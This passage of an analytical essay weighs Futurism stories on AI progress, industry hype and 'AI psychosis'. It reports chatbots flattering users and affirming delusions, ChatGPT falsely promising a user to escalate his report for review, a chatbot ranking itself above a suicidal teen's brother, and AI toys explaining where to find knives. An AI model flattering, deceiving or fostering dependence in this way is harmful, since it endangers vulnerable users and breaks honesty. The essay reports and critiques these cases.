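Later evidence has weakened the sceptical stories in some respects. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled human. In March 2025, the month of the "dead end" story, the figure was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put it at up to 27 hours for public models, on harder tasks, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software, so the figure can't be generalized to all work. It is still hard to reconcile with a plateau, or with Wilkins's *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We've Already Hit Peak AI*, a Futurism story published after GPT-5's release that said progress was "slowing down to a crawl".

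ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test from the ARC Prize Foundation, bears more directly on Riley's argument because a model has to work out unfamiliar environments, where fluent prose won't help. When the test appeared in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The gap suggests that the software around a model still matters a great deal.

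The change is clearest in mathematics. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar reward. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts put the chance of AI solving one by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and a collaborator at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

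These results make Riley's claim that AI can only "remix and recycle our knowledge" outdated, at least as a limit on what it can achieve. Even if the proof only recombines known mathematics, recombination is enough to solve problems that defeated mathematicians for generations. Landymore also took Cropley's study as a bad sign for scientific discovery, although Cropley was talking about writers, artists and designers. The results make that conclusion outdated too, but a proof doesn't show whether a language model can write a great novel.

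The AAAI result has held up better than the headline built on it. Respondents doubted that scaling up the approaches of the time would yield AGI, and progress since then has also used other methods. Landymore's story mentions one, test-time compute, in which a model spends longer working on a problem before it answers, and then quotes the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who called the method "unlikely to be a silver bullet". The method has turned out to matter more than his remark suggests. Whether it counts as scaling, as a current approach in 2025 or as something new is partly a matter of definition, and people also disagree about what would qualify as AGI. The respondents may therefore still prove right about scaling alone, but a reader who took "dead end" to mean that AI would stop improving was badly misled.

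### Replacement CEOs and "Super Intelligence"

Two of Landymore's autumn 2026 stories about industry claims focus instead on the people selling the technology and hardly discuss whether it works.

*New AI Designed to Replace CEOs* (Landymore, 2026), published on 6 September, is a rewrite of a TechRadar report. Software engineers who say their bosses fired them because of AI have built OpenExecutive, a system meant to do a chief executive's job. Its eight AI agents, which run on Anthropic's Claude models, each play a different senior executive and together act as the CEO. The developers describe it, possibly as a joke, as an adviser with "Harvard MBA-level knowledge".

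Landymore says OpenExecutive will "probably not" make CEOs obsolete, because running a company involves things that a machine can't do, but adds that the same is true of employees' jobs. If executives believe that a cheaper tool justifies replacing a worker, they should accept the same reasoning about themselves. Landymore calls that reasoning "specious". Landymore's argument works as a test of consistency whether or not OpenExecutive is any good, but it would fail against an executive who claimed only that AI can do some jobs and not others. Landymore also says that ordinary staff do "almost all the labor", a political judgement that the story doesn't try to support.

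*Tech Leaders Kiss the Ring and Refuse to Call It "AI"* (Landymore, 2026), from 30 October, reports that technology companies are adopting President Donald Trump's new name for artificial intelligence, "Super Intelligence", or SI. Trump had made the change official for government documents by executive order. CNBC found that Microsoft, SpaceX, Meta, Tesla and IBM all used the term in that season's financial documents and communications. One SpaceX filing contained "SI" 85 times, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote of a "Super Intelligence era". Landymore calls this toadying and jokes that the people who build chatbots are more sycophantic than the chatbots.

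CNBC's count shows that the companies adopted the new term, but not that their leaders "refuse" to use the old one, so the headline again overstates the evidence. The mockery is otherwise fair. In AI research, superintelligence means a system far better than people at almost everything, and using the word in an annual report doesn't mean a company has built one. Landymore treats the word as flattery of a president and doesn't address the harder question of how close current systems are to superintelligence.

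## Chatbots and their users: "AI psychosis", companion chatbots and children

Most of the harm described in Futurism's stories about chatbot users involves sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. Even a mediocre model can do this, so a chatbot doesn't need to be very capable to hurt someone. In the worst cases the user becomes psychotic, which means losing touch with reality, usually through delusions (fixed false beliefs) or hallucinations. "AI psychosis" is the press's term, not a clinical diagnosis, for delusions that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use.

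### Who wrote the stories

Futurism helped bring these cases to public notice in June 2025, but Landymore's colleagues wrote most of its early stories. Futurism's list of these stories credits Dupré with *People Are Becoming Obsessed with ChatGPT and Spiraling Into Severe Delusions* and with a story about people who ended up in jail or were committed to hospital. Al-Sibai reported that some users had stopped taking psychiatric medication. Wilkins covered an OpenAI investor whose peers feared he was having a ChatGPT-related breakdown, and *Tech Industry Figures Suddenly Very Concerned* (Wilkins, 2025) described the industry's reaction. Tangermann wrote about a man whom police killed during such an episode. BJGP Life, a site for British family doctors, cited Tangermann and Wilkins in an article advising GPs to recognise excessive chatbot use as a possible trigger for mental health crises.

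Landymore has a byline on at least three stories about chatbots and their users. The one on Futurism's list, *ChatGPT Caught Encouraging Bloody Ritual for Molech, Demon of Child Sacrifice*, reports that ChatGPT recommended bloodletting rituals, gave advice on self-harm and justified murder. Its summary doesn't mention a user who came to believe any of this, so it is better evidence of weak safeguards than of psychosis. Of the other two stories, one covers psychiatrists' views of AI psychosis and the other covers an AI teddy bear.

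### "Almost certainly linked"

Landymore's *Doctors Say AI Use Is Almost Certainly Linked to Developing Psychosis* rewrote a Wall Street Journal report in late 2025. The Journal had written that top psychiatrists "increasingly agree that using artificial-intelligence chatbots might be linked to cases of psychosis" (quoted in *AI Chatbots May Be Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors*). The psychiatrists had seen dozens of patients, or reviewed their files, over nine months. Landymore omitted the "might" and wrote that the doctors agree chatbots "are linked" to psychosis. The headline adds "almost certainly" and the word "developing", which suggests that healthy people are falling ill.

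Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, doesn't go that far. Sakata, who has treated 12 people in hospital for what the story calls AI-induced psychosis, told the Journal that "The technology might not introduce the delusion". In Sakata's account, the user presents the delusion as reality, and the chatbot accepts it and reflects it back. In an earlier essay for Futurism, Sakata wrote that AI wasn't the only factor. Some of the patients had recently lost a job, used alcohol or stimulants, or had a mood disorder.

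The body of the story is more careful than its headline. In the first paragraph, Landymore calls the degree to which AI tools are at fault "a significant topic of debate", and near the end he reports that psychiatrists are wary of declaring outright that chatbots cause psychosis.

Dupré's stories have the same problem with headlines. The headline of *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (Dupré, 2026) says new research "finds" that chatbots "appear to be causing" serious psychological harms, but the story's summary line says a paper "argues" that heavy use "can be linked to" such harms.

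### How a chatbot could feed a delusion

Researchers have proposed several overlapping versions of the mechanism. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that a user's vulnerability and heavy use interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and its tendency to make things up.

It begins when the user voices an unusual belief, perhaps tentatively. A friend might look doubtful or change the subject, but a sycophantic chatbot calls the idea insightful and offers reasons to believe it. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like being agreed with. MDLinx's *AI-induced psychosis* recounts that OpenAI had to withdraw one ChatGPT update because it had made the bot "overly flattering or agreeable".

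Good evidence supports this step. Psychiatrists gave ChatGPT 79 statements that a person with psychosis might plausibly make and, for comparison, 79 that a person without it might make. Every version they tested had a high rate of inappropriate responses to the psychotic statements, and the free version was the most likely to affirm them, according to The Washington Times (2026). Because the psychiatrists wrote the statements, the test measured ChatGPT's responses but not their effect on patients.

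Long sessions then reinforce the belief. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so once it has agreed that the user made a great discovery, its next reply builds on that agreement. The user adds detail, the chatbot elaborates, and the story becomes more complete and personal. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review of patients' use of language models, describes a proposed "amplification spiral" of this sort, in which the chatbot not only fails to correct the delusion but helps build it.

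*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) documents one such spiral. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read over a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, who came to believe that the fate of the world depended on him. ChatGPT encouraged this belief for almost a month. When Brooks realised what had happened and wanted to report it to OpenAI, ChatGPT falsely promised to escalate the conversation for review. Adler also found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. If so, the company could have detected the problem while it was happening.

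In the last step, the user loses contact with people who would object. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, another 2026 review, lists "social substitution", in which the chatbot replaces human company, among the proposed mechanisms. This step is probably the hardest to test, because people who are already isolated may turn to chatbots, and people who are becoming psychotic often withdraw from others anyway.

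A chatbot could cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or trigger an episode in someone already vulnerable, as lost sleep or a bereavement can. It could also worsen existing delusions or merely supply their subject matter, just as people with psychosis have long had delusions about radio and television. The word "linked" covers all of these possibilities, so Landymore's headline is hard to refute but not very informative.

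### Individual patients

Landymore mentions a peer-reviewed case of a 26-year-old woman who was hospitalized twice after coming to believe that ChatGPT let her talk to her dead brother. The chatbot repeatedly assured her that she wasn't "crazy". *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes the case as new-onset psychosis, since she had never been psychotic before. But according to PsyPost, she had a history of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, took antidepressants and stimulants, and had a family history of mental illness. Stimulants can bring on psychosis in some people. She was also a medical professional who understood how the technology worked, so knowing that a chatbot only predicts text evidently doesn't always protect people.

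Landymore leaves out her medical history, which readers need to judge whether the chatbot caused her illness. The story ends by quoting Joe Pierre, who asks why someone would "just happen to coincidentally" become psychotic while using a chatbot. Pierre is the lead author of that case report, but Landymore introduces him only as a UCSF psychiatrist, so readers could easily take the case and the comment as independent support for the same claim.

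A later case is stronger evidence that a chatbot can set off an illness. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness and no history of drug use. He began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis and gradually moved on to deeply personal matters. Over eight weeks he became severely manic. He believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently supported these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians about them. He recovered after treatment, and seven months after leaving hospital he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

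Østergaard concludes that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. It does, but a first manic episode often comes in early adulthood with or without a chatbot. One case also can't show whether the illness or the chatbot use came first. Mania makes people talk more, sleep less and take on grand projects, so its early stages could have increased his chatbot use.

In other patients, something besides the chatbot clearly mattered. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, report on a man in his thirties whose episode they attribute to drugs. The chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice, which is harmful even if it did not help start the illness. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages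 with a chatbot over three months. It told her that someone she liked felt the same way, and its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She arrived at hospital with delusions and hallucinations, but she also had a slight fever and had not slept for a week, so her doctors had to look for a physical illness too.

### How common it is

Landymore writes that around half a million ChatGPT users a week have conversations "showing signs of AI psychosis". The number comes from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of mental health emergencies "related to psychosis or mania" (quoted by Raicu). That is about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users, though OpenAI warned that its estimates are rough, according to The Decoder.

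OpenAI counted signs of psychosis or mania, whatever their cause. Among 800 million people, a great many will have a psychotic illness that has nothing to do with AI, and some of them will talk to ChatGPT about it. Landymore describes the figure as if everyone counted had AI psychosis. The figure is still alarming, because it shows how many people in serious trouble may be getting answers from a sycophantic chatbot.

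*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) examines the hospital records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers searched patients' notes for AI-related keywords, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and read the notes by hand. That left 73 patients. In 28 of them, chatbot use had apparently made the psychosis worse. Another 17 had used chatbots harmlessly, for things like recipes. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.

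The 28 cases of AI psychosis amount to 0.013% of the patients. Dolan (2026) reported the study for PsyPost in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* and highlighted that 61% of the cases involved a first episode of psychosis. The share was 18% among the harmless users and about 29% among the patients with delusions about AI.

Patients in a first episode of psychosis may have had other psychiatric problems before, so the 61% does not by itself show that chatbots make healthy people psychotic. Of the 28 patients, 17 were in a first episode and 25 had a history of psychiatric medication, so at least 14 of those 17 must have had such a history, though some of the medication may have been for the current episode. The researchers judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 18 patients and had become the subject of the delusions in six. They put only three in the "catalyst" category,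 for new symptoms in previously healthy people.

These numbers are very uncertain. Notes mention a chatbot only if the patient brings it up or a clinician asks, and clinicians may question someone more closely during a first episode. The study covers one hospital, and nobody has clinically validated its categories. Bergson and colleagues point out that 24 of the 28 cases came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model with documented sycophancy. But a little over half of the study period falls after that date, and ChatGPT's popularity was growing throughout, so the timing is weak evidence against that model. The researchers say the study's design can't establish causation.

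The researchers say their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07%. That seems to overstate the agreement. Both figures are small, but the first is the share of a hospital's mental health patients over more than three years, and the second is the share of ChatGPT's users in a single week.

An earlier Danish study, which Østergaard also worked on, used a similar method. The researchers searched more than ten million clinical notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings, PsyPost reports. Notes describing potentially harmful use became more common over time. Østergaard told Neuroscience News that part of the rise was probably due to greater awareness among staff, but he thought many more cases had gone undetected.

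Clinicians' impressions are consistent with the records. More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists gave The New York Times overwhelmingly negative accounts of their experiences, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*. One psychologist had seen seven patients in a year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI. Because that psychologist works at Vanderbilt, some of the seven may also be among the 28 in the hospital study.

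The evidence makes it likely that chatbots worsen some people's delusions and plausible that they occasionally trigger a first episode. There is little evidence that they cause psychosis in people who had no vulnerability to it. *The Parallel Consultation* is stricter, stating that the evidence "cannot establish that chatbot interaction causes or exacerbates psychosis", which is correct if the standard is proof. Bergson and colleagues recommend following patients over time and comparing their chat logs with the course of their symptoms, which would provide stronger evidence.

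Companies needn't wait for that proof before making chatbots less sycophantic, and some changes seem to help. OpenAI said in October 2025 that an updated model fell short of the company's desired behaviour 65% to 80% less often across several areas of mental health. OpenAI defined that behaviour itself, so the figure is hard to interpret. But Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which a later model, GPT-5.2 Instant, was more likely than GPT-4o to challenge a delusion.

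### Deaths, lawsuits and companion chatbots

Landymore also writes that ChatGPT "has been linked to at least eight deaths". A Futurism story from the month before gives the number as nine. Neither story explains its count, and such links are often based on what families allege in court.

Dupré has done most of Futurism's confirmed reporting on these suits. *ChatGPT's Dark Side Encouraged Wave of Suicides, Grieving Families Say* (Dupré) covers seven suits filed against OpenAI at once, which allege that ChatGPT caused psychological harm and several suicides. *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (Dupré, 2026) covers a later suit over an Alabama woman's suicide, which alleges that the chatbot stoked her religious delusions. A complaint presents only one side's case, but the chat transcripts families quote can be strong evidence of what the chatbot wrote.

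The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death. Adam had told ChatGPT that it was his only friend apart from, perhaps, his brother. According to court records quoted by PolitiFact, it replied that his brother had met only "the version of you you let him see", whereas it had seen everything and was "Still your friend". In this exchange, a general-purpose chatbot was acting as a companion and, at least by implication, ranking itself above his brother.

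Other companies, including Character.AI, sell companion chatbots, which act as a friend, partner or fictional character. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, alleging that Character.AI's chatbots had drawn him into a harmful emotional and sexual relationship. A federal judge let most of the case go ahead in May 2025. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats that November. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbots were to blame. Dupré wrote much of Futurism's coverage of Character.AI, and none of the stories confirmed as Landymore's is about these cases.

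### The AI teddy bear

Landymore's confirmed story about children concerns Kumma, a talking teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy. In November 2025 the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer group, published tests of AI toys sold for children aged 3 to 12. Futurism's *AI-Powered Toys Caught Telling 5-Year-Olds How to Find Knives* (2025) reported the results and included an interview with RJ Cross, a coauthor of the PIRG report. The copy of this article in a public database of AI incidents has no byline, so there are no grounds for crediting the article to Landymore.

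The toys mostly deflected inappropriate questions in short conversations, but their safeguards weakened in sessions of ten minutes to an hour, about as long as a child might play. Long conversations with chatbots feed delusions in a similar way. Kumma did worst, telling the testers where to find knives and pills, explaining how to light matches, and discussing sexual fetishes at length.

Landymore reported in *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught* that OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model ran Kumma by default, had cut off FoloToy for violating its policies. FoloToy at first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but then suspended sales of all its products and began a safety audit.

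The full headline describes the bear as "Telling Children Terrible Things", but it was talking to PIRG's researchers. The OECD's *AI Toys Expose Children to Inappropriate and Dangerous Content* (2025) likewise overstates the findings by classifying them as harm that is already occurring. The tests showed a serious hazard in a toy on sale to families, but they didn't identify a child who had been harmed.

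Landymore also blames OpenAI's model too much. The story introduces GPT-4o as the model behind the toy and then quotes Kumma's instructions for lighting matches. According to Futurism's earlier story, Kumma was using a model from the French company Mistral when it gave those instructions, and GPT-4o in the sexual exchanges. Both models gave unsafe responses, which suggests that changing the supplier wouldn't be enough to make such a toy safe.

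Landymore is strongest on the questions the suspension leaves open. OpenAI had announced a partnership that summer with Mattel, the maker of Barbie, and Landymore asks whether OpenAI would cut off such a large partner as readily as a small toymaker. They also ask who is checking the other toys built on OpenAI's models, and quote Cross's view that AI toys are "still practically unregulated".

PIRG later said that FoloToy had changed Kumma after its audit, Combs (2025) reports. In January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026), a group that advises parents on technology, advised against AI toys for children aged 5 and under and urged caution for those aged 6 to 12. Lawmakers have since proposed safety checks in Maryland, a four-year pause on AI toys in California, and a federal bill, according to AI Directory.

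Cross told Futurism that toy companies could probably filter out talk of knives and matches, but worried more about what an always-available artificial friend does to a child's social development. Researchers have barely begun to study this. In one University of Cambridge study, which AI Directory also describes, 14 children aged three to five played with a talking toy called Gabbo. The toy sometimes interrupted their play, partly because it couldn't listen while speaking.
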